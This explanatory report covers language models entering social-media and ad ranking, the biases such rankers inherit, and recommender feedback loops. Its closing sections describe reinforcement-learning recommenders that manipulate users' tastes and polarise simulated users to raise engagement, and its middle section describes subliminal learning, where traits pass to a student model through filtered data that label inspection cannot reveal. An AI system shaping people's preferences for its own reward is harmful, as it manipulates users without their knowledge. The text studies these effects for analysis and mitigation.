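In October 2025, Meta described three giant transformers that ran recommendations on Facebook, on Instagram and in advertising (*Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). As with X's ranker, calling these systems transformers does not establish that they involved a language model.

Meta gave more detail in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 29 July, when its finance chief, Susan Li, said that a language model now processes every public post in Instagram's Feed and in Reels, its short-video section. The model analyses each post on dimensions "from topics to tone", and Meta can pass the results to its ranking, recommendation and content-enforcement systems. If the model mistakes irony for abuse, the same error could reach several systems at once. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, and Meta is extending the processing to more of Facebook.

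Li also said that language models generate better training data for the existing recommenders, and that agents built on these models evaluate content quality, detect trends and test ranking changes. Meta launched more changes from these ranking agents in the first half of 2026 than before.

In advertising, language models have moved closer to deciding which ad a person sees. Meta put a first generative model into the retrieval stage of its ad system. It later introduced what it calls the Generative Recommender, which predicts the best ad from the content of ads and the person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad separately.

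An "LLM-native" recommender, built around a language model from the start, was still at the research stage in July. Meta had continued pretraining a large model on recommendation data and found that results improved predictably with scale. It also plans models that would serve both ordinary posts and ads.

东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of Meta's October call, reports that Facebook had finished a worldwide rollout of generative retrieval in its feed and in Reels. The system gives posts semantic labels and generates candidates from them, so it can find a promising post before many people have reacted to it. It covers about a quarter of the feed content that does not come from friends, and half of Reels traffic. Meta has also begun to test whether Muse Wonder, its strongest language model, can improve the recommendation and ad systems on its own.

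That quarter, Instagram's Reels ranker went from scoring each video separately to scoring a sequence of videos together, the opposite of X's choice. A video's score can now depend on the videos around it.

Meta reports many gains, but it credits only some of them to language models. These are the effects it has given for ranking and ad changes:

| Change | Reported | Effect | Role of a language model |
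|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook feed and video ranking | January 2026 | Views of unpaid posts up 7% | Not stated |
| New Reels ranker on Instagram | July 2026 | Sessions up 0.15% | None credited; Meta names faster computation and longer user histories |
| Pilots in Instagram advertising | July 2026 | Actions in advertisers' apps up 1% | Infers what people prefer |
| New user models and ad ranking on Facebook | July 2026 | Ad clicks up 8.3%, conversions up 15.7% | Not stated |
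| Generative retrieval on Facebook | October 2026 | Reels viewing time up 1% | Design borrows from language models |
| Relevance changes to Instagram Reels | October 2026 | Viewing time up more than 4% | Not stated |

The January figure comes from Meta's *2026* (2026), a company page subtitled "AI Drives Performance". "AI" in such statements covers any trained model. The two gains most closely tied to language models are each about 1 per cent, and the larger gains may not come from language models at all.

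### YouTube, LinkedIn, Kuaishou and a shopping agent

YouTube's PLUM, like Facebook's generative retrieval, supplies candidates that another model ranks. Kuaishou went further and replaced its whole multi-stage system with OneRec for some users. LinkedIn attempted the harder task of having 360Brew take over the ranking itself, but the model was still in pre-production in 2025.

A new source of candidates is a comparatively safe place to start. If it proposes a bad video, the ranking model can still put the video at the bottom, where users may never see it. Only filters and the final mixing can catch a new ranker's mistakes. A ranker also has to score hundreds or thousands of items for each request, which makes a very large model expensive to use for ranking.

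In shopping, a language model can deal with the customer directly. Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada six weeks after its launch, according to 东方财富网. Shopping was their most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped through it, and their average order exceeded 200 dollars. Meta plans to earn a commission from merchants on these sales. An agent that finds products for someone also narrows their choice, even if they never see a ranked list.

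### How a release gets through

Engineers can replace these systems one part at a time because the parts pass simple data to each other. The scoring formula needs a probability for each reaction, and it works the same way whether that number comes from an old model or a new one. A typical replacement has four steps.

1. Engineers test the new part offline, on records of what people did in the past.
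2. They run an A/B test on a small share of users.
3. If the main measures rise, usually engagement or revenue, and nothing else that the team tracks gets much worse, the company gives the new version to everyone.
4. That version becomes the baseline for the next test.

Platforms rarely replace a whole system at once, because the replacement may not outperform the old one. OneRec's generator, for example, did not do so until Kuaishou added a ranking step. The need to outperform the existing system also makes successful changes hard to undo, because removing a component means accepting a loss on the measure used to approve it.

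Gradual adoption also means there is no obvious day when a language model took over a feed. Instagram might start by labeling some posts, then label all of them, and then replace the model that writes the labels. Each step is a modest engineering project, and none would look like a new product to users.

The individual gains are small. Li called the July change to Reels the largest improvement from a single ranking release there so far, and it raised Instagram sessions by 0.15 per cent, or 15 extra visits for every 10,000. Nobody would notice that change in their own use of the app, but across 2 billion daily users it amounts to millions of extra visits a day.

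Detecting such an effect takes a very large test. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where d is the relative change to be detected and s is how much users differ from one another, as a multiple of the average. If s is 1, a change of 0.15 per cent requires 16 × (1 / 0.0015)², or about 7.1 million people per group. Instagram can easily find that many, but a small platform cannot.

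### How small changes add up

Suppose a topic makes up 4 per cent of what people see on some platform, and each of 20 successive releases raises that share by 0.5 per cent of its current value. The first release takes it from 4 to 4.02 per cent. After all 20, the share has grown by a factor of

1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.105

The topic has gained about 10.5 per cent and now makes up 4.42 per cent of the feed.

A test needs enough users to catch one of these steps. People differ much more in how often they see a particular topic than in how often they open an app, so let s be 5. By the rule of thumb, a test with 2.5 million users in each group can then reliably detect only changes of about 1.3 per cent or more. Each of the 20 releases would pass without a warning, even if someone were watching the topic's share. Usually nobody has a reason to watch it, because the team is testing a new ranker and the topic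 isn't one of the things it set out to measure.

A holdout group of the same size would easily detect the total, since 10.5 per cent is eight times the detectable change. But the platform would have to keep those users on the old version through all 20 releases and measure the topic in the same way throughout. The second condition is harder to meet once a language model does the labelling. In 2026, Meta began using its Muse models to classify video topics. If a new labeller counts more videos as political than the old one did, the share of political videos will seem to rise in a feed that hasn't changed, and a real decrease could be hidden.

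The calculation assumes that every release changes the share in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to raise or lower the share by 0.5 per cent, the changes would largely cancel, and the typical drift after 20 releases would be only about 2.2 per cent. One possible cause of steady drift in one direction is the launch measure, which stays much the same from one release to the next. If a topic reliably keeps people in the app, each improvement in predicting time spent may raise that topic's share slightly. Another possible cause is a language model with a consistent leaning that supplies labels or training data to one component after another. Neither argument is evidence that this has happened on a real platform, and the companies' accounts of their releases do not give the share of any topic over time.

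X's published weights do show a series of modest changes in one direction. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists the weight on a predicted "not interested":

| Release | Weight | Change from the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | −43.20 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% stronger |
| Mid-October | −52.27 | 10% stronger |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% stronger |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5% stronger |

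No step exceeds 10 per cent, but together they make the penalty 29 per cent larger in about four months. A weight's effect depends on its size relative to the others, and some of those seem to have changed too. Copying a link counted 40 times as much as a like in August, according to Antipov, and about 28 times as much in December, according to the thread. People made these changes deliberately and published them, so anyone could add them up, but a drift in a model's predictions would leave no such list of changes.

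If each release raised a topic's share by 0.5 per cent, 100 releases would raise it by about 65 per cent. A team that needed several years to ship that many changes by hand might need much less time with agents proposing and testing them.

### The case that this is ordinary engineering

Recommender teams worked in small, tested steps long before language models arrived. Testing a change on a few per cent of users limits the damage if it goes wrong, and replacing parts gradually lets engineers see which part caused an improvement. Under this approach, a language model is one more component that teams keep only if it improves the system.

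Users may also benefit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July that language models add an understanding of what a post is about, why it is compelling and what people want from the app. A model that can interpret pictures might catch the toenail-fungus advertisements that systems trained on clicks spread. Semantic labels can help a good post from an unknown author before it has any likes. By October, nearly 45 per cent of the videos Instagram recommended in Reels were less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points from the previous quarter, although Meta credits faster infrastructure as well as better models. Labels for reply bait would remove a reward for posts that manipulate the old formula. X's heavier penalty for "not interested" gives predicted dislike more weight in ranking, even if this reduces engagement somewhat.

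These are reasonable arguments, and nothing in the companies' documents suggests that anyone adopted language models to influence people secretly. The companies' evidence that users are better off is weaker. Li described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". But Facebook gave reshares less weight after it linked viral posts to misinformation, and people also spend time on things they later wish they had skipped. A rise in either measure could mean that the feed is better or only that it is harder to leave.

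Long comparisons that include surveys would help tell these apart, and the large platforms have the means to run them. The gains Meta reported to investors were in views, sessions, viewing time, clicks and conversions. In Facebook's own experiment with quality terms, the one-month result had reversed after two years, which is a reason to ask for more evidence than those gains.

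## Preferences the model carries over from its own training

A language model learns associations from its training text, such as which brands people discuss, what competent prose looks like and which subjects people treat as important. An instruction such as "put the most relevant posts first" doesn't specify what makes a post relevant, so these associations can affect the order. The ranking may then consistently favour some items over others that the platform had no reason to treat differently, even if nobody at the company intends this or knows about it.

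The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists preferences carried over from training as "linguistic and knowledge bias". A model may link a name, a place or a writing style to a particular group even when the input contains no demographic details. Researchers have measured several such biases, often by changing one feature of an item and keeping the rest the same. The evidence comes from experiments, simulations and replayed histories, and none of it comes from a live feed ranked by a language model.

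### Well-known brands and popular items

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. A model with no brand preference would have recommended the real brand about 10 per cent of the time. The models recommended it in all 670 valid trials.

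The preference works mainly as a tie-break. When the invented brand was clearly better, it won about 97 per cent of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3 per cent lower or 1.6 times as many reviews was enough for an invented brand to win half its contests. With the smallest rating advantage in the experiment, the invented brand won 92 per cent of contests judged by GPT-4o-mini but 22 per cent of those judged by Claude. Across 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 per cent of the variation in rankings, and brand explained only 1.2 per cent.

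The 1.2 per cent is an average over trials in which products often differed clearly, so it can hide a larger tilt between products that are nearly tied. A shop with dozens of moisturisers rated around 4.5 has many near-ties. A ranker that picks the familiar brand every time gives the unfamiliar one no chance to collect the reviews that would break the tie, even though the same choice might be sensible for a single shopper.

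Evidence is mixed on whether the same models favour popular items in general. Wang and colleagues report that off-the-shelf language models often have a weaker popularity bias than conventional recommenders, although they can also amplify it. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work with the same result and adds that careful prompting reduces the bias further. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two ways the bias can enter. Fine-tuning on a platform's records can teach a model which items are popular there, and a model without that training still relies on associations with popularity from its pretraining.

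Popularity bias also depends on how a system uses the language model. Park and colleagues compared the popularity of the items people chose with that of the items in ranked lists. Two systems that use a language model to produce training data increased popularity bias on all three datasets. A third, in which the model recommends items directly, kept the bias the same or reduced it slightly. This result may overstate the third system's advantage, because it also recommended items that do not exist, at rates between 4 and 13 per cent, and these may have made its lists look more varied.

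### Position and wording in the prompt

The order in which a prompted reranker processes its candidates can affect the result. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, and presented each pair in both orders. GPT-4 chose the first description 73 per cent of the time for films but only 47 per cent of the time for papers. Llama 3.1 chose the first description 73 per cent of the time for products.

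Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed these data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In the 27 runs with usable records of position, the order of the texts alone determined between 8 and 84 per cent of the choices, with a median of 40 per cent. The effect of order also varied between runs. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11 per cent of the time in one and 49 per cent in the other.

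In a feed, candidates often reach the reranker in the order set by an earlier stage. A preference for the top of the list would then preserve some of that order, and engineers could mistake this for agreement between the reranker and the earlier stage. If the order is arbitrary, such as by upload time, the preference gives arbitrary items an advantage.

Running every comparison in both orders removes the average advantage, but it can hide other tilts. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80 per cent of the time and, in the remaining cases, picks text by a language model 90 per cent of the time. Over both orders, it picks such text in

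0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

of cases. An auditor would find a mild preference of 58 per cent where the underlying one is 90.

The fixed wording around a person's history in a prompt, such as the task description, has a similar effect. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) sorted items into five groups by how closely they related to this wording. Over 80 per cent of a fine-tuned model's recommendations came from the most closely related group, which held only 20 per cent of the items that people later chose.

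### Text that language models wrote

Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. For each of 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films, they paired a description by a person with one by a model. People also judged some of the pairs without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the model's version.

| | GPT-4's text, human judges | GPT-4's text, model judges | GPT-3.5's text, human judges | GPT-3.5's text, model judges |
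|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human judges were 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, so their figures are only a rough baseline. Yu (2025) points out in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that nothing in the prompts identified the author of each text. The models may therefore have responded to style rather than authorship.

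Żatuchin's reanalysis supports the view that models favour a style of writing rather than their own work as such. If models recognised and favoured their own writing, each would choose its own descriptions more often than expected from its general taste. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis would probably have detected an effect above 3.4 points. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. The five models largely share one taste, so a seller who has any of them write a listing may gain with all of them.

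A preference for text written by language models need not come from pretraining. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers, the models that find candidate passages for a search, on 14 datasets. Each dataset paired human-written passages with a language model's versions that had the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages favoured the language model's versions on almost every dataset. The others had mixed preferences, and some clearly favoured human writing.

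The researchers then took three of the retrievers that had not been trained on relevance examples and trained them on a standard set. All three shifted towards the language model's text. The researchers' measure runs from −1, when a language model wrote all of the top five passages, to +1, when people wrote them all. Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012 on the dataset that supplied the training examples.

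The retrievers' preference for model-written text comes from their training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant tended to be more predictable, word by word, than the rest of the collection, and language models also write predictable prose. A retriever can learn to use predictability as a shortcut for judging relevance, and then favor text that is predictable but no more relevant. The standard measure of unpredictability correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), so predictability is probably one of several such cues. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference in two ways. They balanced the training examples so that style no longer separated relevant from irrelevant passages, and they removed the part of each embedding that matched the shortcut.

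### Politics and tone when choosing posts

In *Polarization by Default* (April 2026), Pagan, Barrie and colleagues audited how language models choose social media posts. They collected 5,000 posts from each of Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. In every trial, a model received 100 random posts and returned its top ten. It got at most the first 200 characters of each post, with no author name, like count or information about the reader.

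The audit tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with six prompts that differed only in their opening instruction. One was simply "Rank these posts", and the other five asked for posts that were popular, engaging, informative, of general interest or likely to start a debate. Running each combination of model, platform and prompt 100 times produced 5,400 rankings and 54,000 chosen posts. The paper's headline figure of 540,000 counts every post the models considered.

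A classifier scored each post from 0 to 1 for polarising content, and the chosen posts scored higher than the pool in nearly every condition. The average rise was 0.23 when the prompt asked for debate and 0.15 when it asked for informative posts. It was 0.21 for the bare instruction, which stated no goal, so leaving the goal out did not produce a neutral ranking. The average Twitter post in the pool scored 0.45.

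The models' tendency to select polarising posts may partly reflect a preference for certain topics. Under the bare instruction, the share of Twitter posts about news and social issues rose by 35 percentage points, while the share about daily life fell by 24. A model that favours news over daily life will select more polarising posts even if their tone has no effect on its choices. Topic is unlikely to explain the whole tendency, because the polarisation score predicted the models' choices better than topic did.

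The toxicity of the chosen posts depended on the prompt and the model. When asked for engaging posts, Claude chose posts that scored 0.14 higher for toxicity than the pool on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemini's scored 0.12 higher and GPT-4o Mini's 0.03 higher. When asked for informative posts, all three models chose less toxic ones.

The researchers could measure political tilt only on Twitter, where it favoured left-leaning authors. These authors wrote 17.9 per cent of the posts in the pool but received about 27 per cent of the recommended places on average, a rise of 9.0 points. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4 per cent of the posts and received about 39 per cent of the places, a fall of 4.2 points. Because right-leaning authors still had the larger share, Pagan and colleagues overstate the average result when they write that the recommendations invert the platform's political composition.

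The prompt again made a large difference. The left's share rose by 16.7 points under the prompt for debate and by 14.4 points under the bare instruction, but hardly changed under the prompt for popular posts. Only the prompt for engaging posts gave right-leaning authors more than their share, by 3.6 points. None of these instructions mentions politics. A product team that changed "engaging" to "informative" to reduce toxicity could shift the political mix without knowing it.

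These figures on political leaning are less certain than the number of trials makes them seem. The Twitter data had only 279 authors, and two small language models inferred their politics from profiles and posts. More than a third of the posts came from authors whose leaning remained unknown. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) instead uses verified demographic data from the polling company YouGov, and finds that some links between an author's group and the models' choices persist across providers. However, its sample does not represent Twitter's users, and one of its groups has only 17 people.

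### Personalised political rankings on YouTube

The audit's rankings were the same for everyone. Ghasemian and colleagues studied personalised rankings by replaying YouTube histories, giving each model a person's last ten videos. They report the chance that a video of a given kind ranks above a randomly chosen video of any other kind, so 50 per cent means no preference. Their main results cover people with right-leaning histories, because the data contained too few left-leaning ones.

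YouTube's own order showed no preference for videos that shared a viewer's politics, with a figure of 50 per cent. The language models raised that figure to between 59 and 71 per cent when the instruction asked only for a good match with the viewer's history. The next table gives the results for conspiratorial or extreme videos. The second instruction also asked for variety and told the model to demote such videos.

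| Ranking | Match only | Match, variety and demotion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 29% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 68% | Takes no instructions |
| YouTube's own order | 48% | Not applicable |

With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8, the match-only instruction raised the weighted share of these videos in the top five from 20 to 35 per cent. These shares are rough because GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels, which are error-prone.

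The embeddings method in the table measures how close a video's text is to the text of recent videos, and it promoted problematic videos more than any of the language models did. Most of the rise may therefore come from matching people's histories closely, which requires no political opinion in the model.

Sol's training seems to affect how far it goes along with this. When Ghasemian and colleagues explicitly asked for partisan material in a separate test, Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. They suspect that similar restraint affected its ordinary rankings, but could not observe it.

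Another test used artificial histories to separate the effect of topic from that of party. The models had to choose between videos on the same topic from the other side and videos on other topics from the same side. They mostly followed the topic on abortion and immigration but tended to follow the party on elections, although the prompt did not mention politics. When every candidate video was about the same topic, all the rankers favoured the side that matched the history.

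Under the second instruction, the video most similar to what the person watched next scored 7 to 9 points lower than in the match-only ranking, but still at least as high as in YouTube's order. The instruction restored political variety only to about YouTube's level. A sentence or two in a prompt removed most of the problem here, but someone first had to think to look for it.

### How a tilt passes through labels

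These preferences can also reach a small ranker through its training labels. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes how a large reasoning model can train a smaller ranker for live search. The large model, called the teacher, puts the documents for a query in order. Every pair of documents then becomes a training example, so ten documents give 45 pairs. The smaller model, the student, gives each document a score s. In the usual form of this method, known as RankNet, a pair in which the teacher placed document i above document j adds the following penalty:

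penalty = log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Suppose the teacher ranked a famous moisturiser above an unknown one with identical details. If the student scores them equally, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If it scores the famous one two points higher, the penalty falls to about 0.13, so training pushes the scores apart. The formula doesn't include the teacher's reasons, so an arbitrary tie-break counts as much as a real difference in relevance. A student that sees many such pairs could learn a general bonus for famous names, which would also apply when the products are not tied.

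Labels from language models have other known errors that a student model could learn. Alaofi (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, found that some models agree with human judges about as well as people agree with one another. But the models marked more passages as relevant than people did, and adding the words of a query to a random passage strongly influenced their labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studied how gender and cultural biases in generated training data affect models trained on it. It covered ten classification and writing tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about feeds.

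A company may also use a language model to judge whether the new ranking is better. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that the judge might favour rankers built on language models, and might penalise a good ranker whose results don't match how it rates relevance. If the same model supplies the labels and judges the ranking, a mistake in the labels can carry over into the ranking and raise its score.

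#### Subliminal learning

In these cases, someone could in principle find the tilt by inspecting the labels. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), shows that this may not always work. The researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to answer with a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

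The result holds only when teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both start from the same pretrained network, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. In their account, a student with the same network can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the love of cats. In another network, the direction that stands for cats has different side effects on numbers. When the researchers applied directions from the model OLMo, number lists from the model Qwen became harder to predict.

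Sharing a base model makes the transfer much stronger, but later work shows that it is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied small models with about 160 million parameters. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had processed their training data in different orders, 19 per cent of students did, typically by less than one point.

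The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common method called LoRA that takes less computing power, and not when they trained the whole network. Tang and colleagues found it in a small model even when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model named a wolf in up to 50 per cent of answers when the system prompt matched its training, but in only about 13 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 9 per cent before training.

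These experiments tested favourite animals and similar traits, so their relevance to feeds is an inference. A company would meet the condition if it had a model label its posts and then trained a copy of the same model as its ranker, but not if its ranker started from random weights and learned from clicks. For most platforms, the more likely problem is visible bias in the labels that nobody checks for.

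### The same tilt on many platforms

If many platforms build on a few base models, their mistakes may no longer be independent. Suppose each of ten platforms shifts a topic's share of recommendations by about 5 percentage points, some up and some down at random. The average shift would typically be about 5 / √10, or 1.6 points, and the shifts would partly cancel out for someone who used several platforms. If all ten use the same model with the same tilt, they all shift the share by about 5 points in the same direction. A researcher who compared the platforms might take their agreement as a sign that nothing was wrong.

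Some evidence suggests that different models can share the same tilts. All three companies' models chose the famous brand in every equal contest, the five models in Laurito and colleagues' study preferred similar prose, and all three models in Pagan and colleagues' audit overrepresented left-leaning authors. Models from different companies are trained on overlapping collections of text, which may explain this.

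Other preferences differ between models. Sol and Qwen3.8 treated extreme videos in opposite ways under the same prompt, and Claude chose fewer posts by women while the other two chose slightly more. The largest platforms also tend to use their own models, such as Gemini at YouTube, Grok at X and Muse at Meta. The argument applies better to smaller services that rent a model, such as Bluesky's feed builder Attie, which runs on Claude according to Pagan and colleagues.

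Platforms can still compare a feed with the one their old ranker produces for a holdout group, and researchers can compare it with a chronological order or the choices of human judges, although all of these baselines have biases too. These comparisons become harder if companies retire the old rankers and replace the human judges with language models.

### Older rankers and later stages

Rankers trained on clicks tend to recommend what is already popular, because popular items appear in far more of their training examples. Replacing such a ranker with a language model might reduce this bias while adding another. Pagan and colleagues leave open whether language models produce more or less bias overall than traditional recommenders. Ghasemian and colleagues found that language models increased politically matching videos relative to YouTube's own order, but so did older, less capable methods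 such as embeddings.

Later stages can also weaken a tilt. Suppose a platform adds a quality label between 0 and 1 to its scoring formula with a weight of 0.2, and the labelling model scores formal prose 0.05 too high. A formal post then gains 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 in the final score. This could change the order of posts within 0.01 of each other, but not of posts A and B in the earlier example, which were 0.10 apart. If the ranker instead learns from clicks how much to rely on the label, it may learn to ignore the label, though people's reactions could also reinforce the tilt over repeated training.

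How much a model's preferences affect the final ranking depends on which stage uses the model, since no later stage can restore a post lost in retrieval. The YouTube experiment used the language model in the last stage, and the audit had the model choose ten posts from a hundred with no other ranker involved. Both therefore measured the models' preferences with little else in the system to weaken their effect.

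## What happens when a ranker learns from people's reactions

A language model already has leanings from pretraining before anyone opens the feed, and most ranking models also keep learning from the people who use the feed. The items shown affect what people click, and those clicks become the next training data. This feedback loop can change people without anyone intending it, because a system can get more clicks by changing what people like as well as by finding things they already like.

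### A two-step example

Suppose a person clicks on type A videos with probability 0.5 and on type B videos with probability 0.4. Seeing one B video, whether or not the person clicks on it, raises the probability of clicking on the next B video to 0.8. The system shows one video today and one tomorrow.

| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| A | B | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
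| B | A | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| B | B | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A ranker that looks one step ahead shows A on both days, for an expected total of 1.0 clicks. A ranker that looks two steps ahead shows B on both days, for an expected total of 1.2, because it gives up 0.1 clicks today to gain 0.3 tomorrow. Afterwards the person prefers B. The engineers asked only for clicks, but changing the person's taste was the way to get the most clicks.

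Systems that look ahead usually count later clicks for less than immediate ones. If a click tomorrow is worth γ times a click today, showing B twice is better whenever

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which means whenever γ is above one third. A longer view strengthens the case for B. Over ten days, A brings 5.0 clicks and B brings 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6.

These numbers don't show whether the change is good or bad, since B could be chess lessons or conspiracy videos. The person's taste may not even have changed, because they may always have been ready to enjoy chess lessons but never have seen one. The clicks look the same either way, so a preference shift is hard to identify in a platform's records.

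### Rankers that plan ahead

Engineers usually use reinforcement learning to build systems that look ahead. Such a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts to increase its total reward over many steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines when a recommender trained this way would manipulate people's opinions to get more engagement later, a behavior it calls user tampering. A recommender can have this incentive even if it keeps no record of anyone's opinions.

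They distinguish a system that could learn to tamper from one that does. A system exploits tampering if its recommendations sometimes differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. In the two-step example, B would stay at 0.4 in that world, so the far-sighted ranker would show A. Its actual choice of B therefore counts as tampering.

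Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users, showing each of them 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side. With left-leaning users, the trained system spent about the first quarter of the session testing their politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The centrist, whom it could not usefully polarise, got articles that matched their initial opinions.

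The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows only that a learning system can find and use such an effect. A crude alternative did about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. But the narrow gap also suggests that, at least in this small simulation, avoiding manipulation would have reduced engagement very little.

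Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure such shifts and train against them. They represent a person's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, and engagement is high when the two match. Their measure of a shift compares two versions of the same person:

shift = Σ (engagement under the person's current tastes − engagement under baseline tastes)

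The sum covers every item the person chose. One baseline is the person's initial tastes. The other is the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The researchers call these baselines "safe shifts". They claim that a ranker which stays close to them is unlikely to do much damage, not that either is ideal.

The table gives total engagement in their simulation, judged by each set of tastes.

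| Ranker | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning ranker got the most engagement, but from items that the same people would not have liked at the start. The short-sighted ranker also changed people's tastes, but less. Adding the penalty reduced the planning ranker's engagement by about 30 per cent, to 8 per cent below the short-sighted ranker's.

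A real platform can't observe people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model on records of what people saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would shift under a ranker not yet deployed. The model put the planning rankers with and without the penalty in the right order, but it overestimated the one without, giving it a combined score of 8.91 (higher is better) when the true figure was 6.33. The researchers also designed the simulation to give a planner a reason to shift tastes, and they say real settings may not provide one.

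### Short-sighted rankers and long tests

Training a ranker only on the next click hides the incentive to change its readers but doesn't remove it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how that incentive can come back. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can do better either by improving its predictions or by making its readers more predictable.

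The experiments used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies the copies' training settings. In one test, an agent chose in each round between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. Agents trained only on the current round's reward should defect, and without selection they almost always did. In large populations with selection, they often cooperated. Agents that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the procedure compared them, so it copied them, and cooperation spread without any agent having to look ahead.

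The researchers found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender, where seeing a topic at the top of the page always increased a reader's interest in it. Selection among 20 recommenders made them accurate sooner and also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that level, selection was associated with less change. A weak system may be unable to use an incentive that a stronger one would find.

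A/B tests also select among rankers. Suppose a company compares two short-sighted versions of its feed. Version X shows A. Version Y shows B, perhaps because a new language model rates B's style highly. After one day X is ahead by 0.5 clicks to 0.4, but after two days Y is ahead by 1.2 to 1.0. If the company runs the two-day test, it will launch Y, the version that changed people's tastes. If it repeats this with every release, such changes could accumulate even though none of its rankers optimizes for future clicks.

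Companies do test whether people come back. In the seven-day test of *Multi-Decoder OneRec* on Kwai, the number of users who returned after a week rose by 0.19 per cent. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. In a thirty-day test, seven-day retention rose by 3.73 per cent. Choosing ranking strategies from test results can also be automated. The agent in *A/B Agent* uses the results of live tests to tune its next ranking strategy. It raised the value of sales by 4.8 per cent in a short-video shopping service.

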